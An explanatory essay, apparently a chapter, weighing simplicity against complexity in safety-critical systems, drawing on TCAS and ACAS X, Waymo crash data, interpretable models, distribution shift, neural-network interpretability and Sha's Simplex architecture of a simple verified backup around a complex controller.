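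The method was also expensive, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest now that language models can write programs cheaply. But versions that come from one model, or from models with similar training data, may share more mistakes than the programs written by 27 people did. Anyone who relies on such versions should measure how often they fail together. A backup that works on a different and simpler principle is less likely to share the main system's faults.

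### Robust to expected shocks, fragile to others

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, describes a drawback of adding protection. It uses simple models to study designs optimised for uncertain conditions with limited resources. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) summarises their argument that such designs can be very robust to known kinds of failure but very sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated shocks.

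For example, a forester manages 100 trees in a row and can afford three firebreaks. A fire burns every tree between the nearest breaks on either side of it. In past records, 90% of sparks landed among the ten trees at the western end, near a road, and the rest were spread evenly among the other 90.

| Position of the firebreaks | Average loss with the recorded pattern | Average loss if 90% of sparks land in the east |
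|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced (four blocks of 25) | 25 trees | 25 trees |
| Tuned to the records (blocks of 5, 5, 45 and 45) | 9 trees | 41 trees |

The tuned forest does much better than the evenly spaced one as long as future fires follow the pattern in the records. If the road moves, the tuned forest does much worse. Even while the pattern holds, one fire in ten burns 45 trees, so the forester has replaced frequent moderate losses with frequent small ones and a few large ones.

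Both layouts have three firebreaks, so the example isolates the effect of tuning. In real systems, tuning usually also adds parts, such as sensors, controls and special rules for each expected danger. The 2013 paper compares such systems to an organism whose regulation protects it against changes in its surroundings but can be attacked by a microbe, killing the organism.

A forest with no firebreaks loses all 100 trees in every fire, so none of this makes the unprotected system preferable. But it does suggest examining how a complex system with a good safety record performs under conditions its designers did not plan for. Aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars both have good overall figures but weaknesses under such conditions.

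### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. For decades this was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic is a large set of hand-written rules. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe these rules and the replacement they helped to develop at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

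TCAS extends the two aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates how soon and how closely they will pass. If both the time and the distance are small, it works out the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough. That outline is easy to follow, but engineers added many rules to allow for faulty measurements, slow pilots and several aircraft at once. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the FAA, the logic by then included rules "whose justification has been lost".

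On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft went down. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but its rules did not allow for this. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

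The replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), has no such rules for choosing an instruction. Engineers produce its logic as follows.

1. They write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, expressed in probabilities. It includes a wide range of reaction times.
2. They assign costs to outcomes. A near collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing or strengthening an earlier instruction costs something extra.
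3. A computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. At each step, it finds the instruction with the lowest expected cost for every combination of positions and speeds.
4. It stores the results in a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the answer.

The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The penalties make the designers' priorities explicit. For instance, if a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 units and an alert has a penalty of 1, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

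Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the two systems on the same simulated encounters.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near collision, as a share of the risk with no system | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Alerts when aircraft were safely 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Alerts when aircraft were safely 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 |
| Alerts on approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

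ACAS X nearly halved the collision risk and gave 40% fewer alerts overall. Unnecessary alerts are also a safety problem, because they interrupt pilots and may lead them to distrust the system. The one bad result was extra alerts, not collisions, on parallel approaches, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. The engineers had not modelled these approaches explicitly, because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. As Carlson and Doyle's theory would predict, the optimised table did worst in a situation missing from its model.

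The table is too large for anyone to check by reading it. The developers replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and generated others from a statistical model of US airspace. They also simulated particular procedures with deliberate errors by pilots and controllers, and reused the stress tests that engineers had applied to TCAS. Experts examined the results and adjusted the logic, and the team went through this cycle six times. Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, applied a mathematical method that calculates the probability of a bad outcome over a whole model, which simulation only samples. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, from a computing centre in Massachusetts, reports billions of simulated flight hours. These checks depend on the accuracy of their models, so a wrong assumption about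 pilots shared by the table and the simulation would go unnoticed. Replaying real encounters reduces that risk.

A defender of simplicity can reply that TCAS, the system ACAS X replaced, was already complex. It was a tangle of rules that its own engineers no longer fully understood, and an inspector could read a rule and learn what it did but not why it was there. With ACAS X, people can inspect the model, the penalties and the short procedure that produces the table, and they can update the table without changing any code. When plots of a simplified version showed alerts starting later than TCAS veterans expected, the engineers could explain that if two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be better to wait a moment and see which ends up higher.

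I think this reply is largely right about ACAS X.

The reply does not apply to most learned components, however. An inspector can read the model that people wrote down and from which the ACAS X table comes, but a neural network trained on examples has no equivalent to read.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that rely heavily on learned components, for example to recognise pedestrians and predict their movements. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58.

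Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. One is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, titled *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The other used insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

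| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would typically report to police | 68% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |

The main difficulty is that companies report more of their crashes than private drivers do. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while many drivers never tell the police about theirs. Waymo therefore compares only the more serious kinds of crash, and raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo also weights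 the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

IIHS researchers reviewed several companies' crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met that standard. Waymo's advantage varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and in Austin its rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. IIHS also criticised the federal data because companies need not report their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily. The results therefore cannot show that driverless cars in general are safe.

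Critics also object that human averages include drunk and drowsy drivers and people in old cars. The insurance study partly answers this, since Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newest vehicles. But nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so Waymo can't yet be compared with them. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. American roads have only about one death per 100 million miles, so Waymo's record is still too short to conclude much about deaths alone.

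The reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. By Waymo's count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across companies, a method that requires no mileage data but cannot measure how often crashes happen. The paper describes its results as consistent with the large reduction at intersections.

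Several of Waymo's known failures involved conditions that are rare in ordinary driving.

- **Power cut.** In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, treating them as four-way stops. But cars sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding, and so many asked at once that a backlog built up and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A post at Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that some robotaxis blocked others.
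- **Floods.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which cars on faster roads might slow down, but not stop, for a flooded lane.
- **Roadworks.** Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed highway work areas. In Phoenix, they passed signs announcing that a ramp was closed.

California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents at one of the construction sites had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay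 stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so its headline comparison does not establish how safe the cars are there.

It can also be hard to confirm that a repair worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator is examining whether a 2025 software update kept the cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents came after the update. Stopped school buses are routine in traffic, so unusual conditions don't explain every failure.

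These figures compare a complex machine with human drivers, who are hardly simple or well understood, so they do not show that a complex machine outperforms a simple one. But nobody has built a simple machine that can drive through San Francisco. City traffic produces a great variety of disturbances, and by Ashby's law a car needs a correspondingly large variety of responses. The alternative is to reduce the disturbances, as a railway does by running on its own track, or as California did by keeping the cars off freeways.

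The blackout supports a better objection, which is that thousands of cars with the same software and support staff can go wrong together. When one person drives badly, the drivers nearby are usually unaffected. An average crash rate does not capture the risk of many cars failing at once. This risk resembles the shared failures in the redundancy calculation, where adding more units of the same kind hardly helped.

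### Which version of the argument survives

These cases count heavily against the priority view, which puts simplicity before performance. That view would have ruled out a driverless car service that Waymo estimates had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. Designers can often remove accidental complexity, as ACAS X's engineers did when they replaced old rules with a model, but some complexity is what makes a system safer.

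The safety-core view also needs adjusting. Under this view, collision avoidance should be kept simple because it is a safety net beneath air traffic control, yet ACAS X, the safer version, contains a 300-megabyte table. The view can accommodate ACAS X if the requirement is that people can check the core thoroughly, whether or not they can read all of it.

The justification view fits both cases best. The developers of ACAS X and Waymo could support their systems' complexity with measurements, because simulated encounters are easy to run in large numbers and injury crashes are common enough to count. Such support is much harder to get when the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure, as Butler and Finelli argue. A missile early-warning system cannot build up a record of false alarms that started wars, so its designers have to rely much more on understanding how it works.

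## Simple models and learned models compared

According to Premise 4, learned components add complexity that people understand poorly. Designers accept that complexity because they expect better predictions, and they often get them. But under some conditions, which statisticians can describe fairly precisely, a short formula predicts better than an elaborate model.

### Bias and variance

A model with many adjustable parameters can match its training data closely and still predict new cases badly. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain this with a standard formula:

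prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

If many analysts each draw their own sample from the same source, fit the same kind of model to it and predict the same quantity, bias is the gap between the true value and the average of their predictions. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and that average. Noise is whatever no model could predict, such as measurement error. The error of any one prediction is the sum of the bias, that prediction's deviation from the average, and the noise. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the average squared noise, because the deviations and the noise each average to zero and are independent of each other.

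A flexible model usually has low bias because it can take almost any shape, but high variance because it fits random variation in its sample. In an invented example, a simple model predicts a temperature 2° too low on average, with a typical scatter of 1°. A flexible model is right on average but has a typical scatter of 3°. The noise is 2°.

| | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Average squared error |
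|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, small sample | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Flexible model, small sample | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Simple model, four times the data | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 8.25 |
| Flexible model, four times the data | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |

Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, but more data does not reduce bias. A simple model has more bias and less variance than a learned model, so it predicts more accurately on small samples and less accurately on large ones.

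Aikman and colleagues borrow a more realistic case from Gigerenzer and Brighton, who used daily temperatures in London in 2000. They treated a cubic curve through the year's temperatures as the truth, drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it, and fitted polynomials of different degrees. The cubic predicted the whole curve best, as expected. But a quadratic beat a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the tenth-degree polynomial can reproduce a cubic exactly, if its extra terms are zero. With only 30 observations, the fitting procedure couldn't determine that those terms should be zero.

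Investment gives a more extreme example. Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice tells investors how to balance risk against return, but they first have to estimate how each asset behaves and how each pair moves together. For 25 assets, that means 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. A cruder rule is to put an equal share into each asset, which requires no estimates, so the shares don't vary with the sample of data used. According to Aikman and colleagues, Markowitz himself split his retirement savings this way. DeMiguel and colleagues found in 2009 that with 25 assets, the optimised portfolios needed more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares. Hardly any company lasts that long, so waiting for more data is impractical.

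The same reasoning works in medicine, where Aikman and colleagues describe a decision tree for people with suspected heart attacks. It asks at most three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular abnormality? If so, the patient goes to intensive care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main symptom? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary ward.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other symptom on a short list? If so, the patient goes to intensive care, and otherwise to an ordinary ward.

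The tree can assign patients more accurately than a logistic regression (a standard statistical model) that uses all the information. But Aikman and colleagues, whose main interest is simpler capital rules for banks, accept that ignoring information cannot improve a prediction when the probabilities are already known. It helps when people have to estimate the probabilities from too little data.

### Why very large networks escape the pattern

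Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so by this reasoning they ought to predict terribly. Many predict very well.

Statistical learning theory measures the complexity of a class of models by its *capacity*, the largest number of points that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a capacity of three, because they can split the corners of a triangle in every way but can't do this for any set of four points. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to capacity. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the waves y = sin(αx) have a single parameter but unlimited capacity, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can pass above some points and below the others.

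The central theorem concerns the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new cases. With high probability, for every model in the class at once,

gap ≤ c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

where d is the capacity, m the number of training examples, δ the chance that the guarantee fails and c a constant. If d is small compared with m, the error an engineer sees in training is close to the error users will get. If d is enormous, the formula promises nothing.

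Engineers have a reason to prefer simple models even in a world that may not be simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose an engineer ranks 100 classes of models from lowest to highest capacity and penalises the higher-capacity classes. Sterkenburg calculates that if the best model is in the 25th class, the guaranteed error margin is about half what it would be without the penalty. If the best model is in the last class, the margin is only 2% or 3% larger than it would be without the penalty.

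Large networks break the rule without performing worse. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the experiments, beginning with one by Zhang and colleagues in 2017. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard set of labelled photographs with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Ordinary networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly.

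| | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Low | Low |
| Random labels | Low | High |

Neural networks with enough capacity to memorise random labels still did well on new photographs when trained on true labels. They did almost as well without the usual penalties on complexity. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues found that as models grow, their error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical theory suggests, but often falls again once the models are large enough to fit every training example. The error sometimes drops below its earlier minimum.

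The usual explanation is that training tends to select certain models from the many that fit the data perfectly. For example, a model might have two weights that must add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all work. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Starting from (0, 0), it raises both equally and arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. Researchers have proved that it behaves this way in linear models and suspect something similar in deep networks. A larger network can fit the data perfectly in more ways, so its smoothest perfect fit may be smoother than any a smaller network can produce. In the linear cases mathematicians have worked out, the result is a smooth curve that predicts well, plus very narrow spikes that reach the noisy training points and rarely affect predictions for new ones.

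Many researchers describe this preference as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning, because the classical theorem is about classes of models while the new explanations are about single models. They know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of a single model to good prediction. They add that what counts as simple for a single model depends on the language used to describe it. Small weights or smooth curves may well suit photographs, but that is an assumption about photographs that needs to be defended.

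The classical theorem still holds, but it only sets out what an engineer must do to have a guarantee in advance. It does not imply that models built without one will fail. A network's near-zero training error is almost no evidence that it will work on new cases, since networks can reach the same error when trained on random labels. A separate test is much more informative. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 randomly chosen test cases are enough to measure a finished model's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is.

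That figure weakens the case for simplicity considerably, but only where future cases come from the same source as the test cases and the tolerable error rate is high enough to measure. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone cannot settle whether a model is reliable, because every estimate of error rests on assumptions, and those behind a deep network are too complex to examine properly. Networks can also assign more than 99% confidence to images they have misclassified, and they tend to become more overconfident as the images grow less like their training data. Scorzato exempts uses such as drug discovery, where a network only suggests candidates and a laboratory checks them, but a real-time safety system usually has no such check.

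### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for using simple models where the stakes are high is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be less interpretable. She finds that short rules and scores often predict about as well as neural networks when the data come as a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure.

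Rudin came to this view while helping to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them, and its most accurate models were short ones built this way. Interpretability may therefore improve accuracy when analysts can correct their data, but a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure that improvement.

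A method called CORELS produces rules of this kind. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. It produced three rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 inputs. Simple rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

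However, COMPAS is a weaker example than it seems. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The comparison is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but little evidence about whether a complex learned model would have done better. Rudin's grid project is more relevant, as are other studies she cites in which standard and interpretable learning methods predict reoffending about equally well.

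Rudin considers two possible regulations. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Both would apply the justification view, under which whoever wants complexity has to show what it adds. The weaker one avoids having to define "equally well" in law. Both depend on someone making a serious attempt at the interpretable model, which can be hard. Finding the best short list of rules for such a model is computationally difficult, and Rudin says many organisations have no staff trained to do it.

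### When many models fit equally well

A mathematical argument suggests that luck is not the only reason simple models do well on such problems. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why, when many different models perform well on the same problem, a simple one is likely to be among them. The argument pictures a space of all possible models, with similar models close together, and assumes that simple models are spread fairly evenly through it, so that every part of the space has one reasonably near. If the good models occupy only a tiny region, it may contain no simple model, but a region wider than the gaps between simple models must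 contain at least one.

The set of models that score close to the best possible tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends on many things that no database records. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how noise makes it easier to overfit, so analysts restrict themselves to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class scores close to the best possible.

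The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. It is also much less persuasive when outcomes have little noise. The correct label for a photograph of a dog is rarely in doubt, so a model that is wrong a tenth of the time is missing a real pattern in the images.

### Tables, images and control

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin, with one large exception. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see exactly what a patient's age, for instance, contributes to a risk score.

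The bias–variance formula seems to favour simple models most when samples are small, but a neural network called TabPFN is an exception. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that TabPFN beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Its developers had already trained it on a huge number of artificial tables. That training built in strong assumptions about what tables look like, which leaves much less to learn from a new table and in effect removes much of the variance. A small dataset is therefore no longer enough reason to expect a simple model to win, though TabPFN's results don't measure how much less accurate a carefully built interpretable model would be.

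The gap between simple and learned models is large for images and language. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists scores of 0.58 for an older kind of classifier and 0.91 for a modern network on a standard photograph-sorting test. On a scale used for machine translation, older statistical methods score 28 and a modern network 42.

Short rules are hard to apply directly to images and text, partly because the individual inputs mean nothing on their own. A photograph of just 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no one can tell from any single number whether it shows a ship. A short rule has to refer to something meaningful, such as a funnel or a mast, which a program must first find in the pixels. Words pose the same problem because their meaning depends on the words around them. Designers can have a network find the features and then apply readable rules to them, as in the bird-identification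 models that name markings before species, but finding the features is the hard part, and it still happens inside the network.

How well a simple model can control a system depends largely on what the controller has to sense. Small models can do very well where scientists know the equations and a few instruments measure the system's state. Lukas gives the example of drug dosing, where a model with about four parameters uses equations that describe how the body processes a drug. A neural network may instead learn accidental patterns in when nurses took blood. A car that steers by camera must first interpret images, with all the difficulties that involves.

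### When conditions change after training

All the guarantees so far assume that new cases resemble the training data. That assumption can fail when hospitals change their procedures or economies go through cycles, and Steffen Lukas's *Epistemic Compression* argues that simple models do better in such conditions. The paper distinguishes stable fields such as protein folding, where the underlying rules never change, from shifting ones such as medicine and finance. In a shifting field, a powerful model learns details that soon stop being true. Collecting more data may not help, because old data go out of date as new data come in.

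Lukas supports this partly with new analyses. One used data from 68,546 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die in hospital. Both models were trained on data from the years up to 2014. Each model's score is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Intensive care stays | Simple model with nine inputs | Neural network |
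|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training period) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network scored higher than the simple model in every period, including both that came after training, so on these figures alone a hospital would have identified high-risk patients better with the network. Lukas counts the result as a win for the simple model because its score hardly changed, while the network's fell by 0.194. Much of that fall may be ordinary overfitting that a separate test would have exposed in 2014, because the network's 0.954 seems to reflect how well it fitted data it had already seen.

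The simple model has an advantage here because its early score was a reliable guide to its later ones. Anyone who accepted the network because of its score of 0.954 would have been badly misled. That reliability matters a good deal for assurance, but it is a different advantage from making better predictions.

Results on loans from the website LendingClub give stronger support. A network trained on loans from 2011 and 2012 scored 0.720 on that period and 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. A regression with eight inputs improved over the same years, to at least 0.694, and so outscored the network on the later loans. However, one of the regression's inputs was the interest rate, which LendingClub set according to its own assessment of the borrower, so some of its performance may come from a more complicated model.

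The paper then gathers results from 15 fields. An index that rates each field as stable or shifting matched the kind of model that won in 13 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the paper judges the two groups differently. In stable fields the winner is the model with the better score, while in shifting fields it is usually the one whose score drops less. Judged by the better score listed in the paper, simple models win six of the ten shifting fields, lose three and tie one. That still favours simple models, but ten fields are too few for a firm conclusion. Lukas also rated the fields partly from data on how models had performed in them, so the index is not a fully independent prediction.

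The comparisons in the stable group are also odd. The "simple" entry for board games is Stockfish, a highly sophisticated chess program, and the one for weather is conventional forecasting, which simulates the atmosphere on supercomputers.

Lukas admits a selection problem. The paper includes only high-stakes fields in which somebody had published a comparison of simple and complex models under changed conditions, which leaves out fields such as language modelling where complex models plainly do better. Lukas argues that another bias works in the opposite direction, because researchers are more likely to publish such tests of complex models when those models do well. Both biases are plausible and nobody has measured either, so Lukas is right to call the synthesis exploratory.

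Lukas recommends training a transparent model and a complex one on the same data, testing both under changed conditions, and adopting the complex one only if it is significantly better. This advice does not depend on the count. It resembles Rudin's weaker rule but requires a more demanding test.

### Making the network itself simpler

No short formula works for images and language, so researchers have tried to build neural networks that people can understand. Ordinary networks are hard to understand because their parts depend heavily on one another. Almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a single unit often takes part in many unrelated tasks.

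In November 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao published *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the connection weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

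One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The surviving circuit is small enough to describe:

1. One part of the model detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another registers whether it is single or double.
2. When the text is about to end, a later layer looks back to the opening mark and copies its type.
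3. The model outputs the matching mark.

For such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. An engineer can check a circuit this small one part at a time, almost as Turing wanted to check a long addition column by column.

The team estimated that its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At any given size, sparser models were easier to read but worse at predicting. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading language models have many billions. The team also explained circuits for only a few hand-picked tasks.

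Other researchers study the large models that people already use. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps its model Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach an answer. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation, so it has some of the weaknesses of any post-hoc explanation. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That month, a team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The tool was worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the network's internal signals. The simple model was therefore better for monitoring the complex one in this task, although a probe can detect that a request is harmful without revealing how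 the network will respond to it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish not knowing what a trained network has learned from not knowing why training produced that result. Circuit analysis and probes address only the first problem. In August 2026, they concluded that the debate over the second was still "far from settled". An assessor who can read a circuit knows what that circuit does, but has no general theory for predicting how the rest of the network will respond to an input unlike any in its training data.

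## Putting a simple safeguard around a complex system

Engineers who can't predict what a component will do can still limit the harm it causes. For example, after major surgery, a patient can often press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump limits how much it delivers and how often. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses such a pump as an example of a system that must be safe even though one part of it can't be verified.

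The safety-core view applies the same reasoning to software. Sha, who devised the Simplex architecture, argued for this view in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

### Sha's model of reliability

Sha began with three postulates. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* lists them as "Complexity Breeds Bugs", "All Bugs are Not Equal" and "All Budgets are Finite". Sha used "complexity" to mean the number of cases someone has to check to establish that a program is correct. The second postulate means that programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly but struggle to find the last few. The third means that a company that wants several versions of a program has to divide its effort among them.

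Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the article, gives the formula Sha chose to fit these postulates:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that the program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Suppose that k, t and the complexity of a full-featured program are all 1, and the budget is 10. One program that gets the whole budget has a reliability of e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If three teams each get a third of the budget, each of their programs has a reliability of only e^(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote among the three works when at least two programs work. The probability of that is 0.833, so dividing the budget makes the system less reliable.

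Now suppose the company spends half the budget on the full program and half on a backup that does only the essential job and is a tenth as complex. The full program's reliability is e^(−0.2) = 0.819, and the backup's is e^(−0.02) = 0.980. If a perfect monitor switches to the backup whenever the full program fails, the system fails only when both programs fail. The probability of that is 0.181 × 0.0198, or about 0.4%.

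| Design | Chance of failure, budget 10 | Chance of failure, budget 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Three complex programs with a majority vote | 16.7% | 0.26% |
| Two complex programs with a perfect monitor | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Complex program and simple backup with a perfect monitor | 0.36% | 0.004% |

In the model, one version beats three only for budgets below about 22 on this scale. With more money, each version becomes reliable enough for the vote to help. Tröger (2014), in *Software Dependability*, is therefore wrong to conclude from the model that one version always beats three.

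The simple backup does best at both budgets, but part of its lead depends on the assumption of a perfect monitor. With that monitor, even two equally complex programs fail only 3.3% of the time at the lower budget, and making the backup simple cuts this about ninefold, to 0.36%. If the monitor misses one failure in ten, the 0.36% rises to 2.1%, nearly all of it from the missed failures. The calculation also leaves out the effort of building the monitor and assumes that the two programs fail independently. Sha chose the formula to satisfy the postulates, not to fit data, so it explains why a simple backup might help but can't predict how much.

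### Checking results and checking recovery

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program called bubble sort is correct, but can't prove the same of a faster, more complicated one. They can safely use the fast program as follows.

1. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified routine, which cannot add, delete or change any items.
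2. When the fast program finishes, the routine checks that the items are in order.
3. If they are not, or if the program takes too long, bubble sort does the job instead.

Checking a list of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500, so the check adds little work. The final list is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program, and a fault in that program can at worst make the user wait.

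This works because it is easy to check whether a list is sorted. In a vehicle or an aircraft, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct before carrying it out. Sha's solution was to check whether the system could still recover afterwards, which is easier. The Simplex architecture makes this check continuously.

1. The *performance controller*, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
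2. The *monitor* works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the verified *backup controller* could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over.
5. Once the system is well within its safe range, the monitor can return control to the performance controller.

The *recovery region* is the set of states from which the backup can succeed. It is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. A fast car one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

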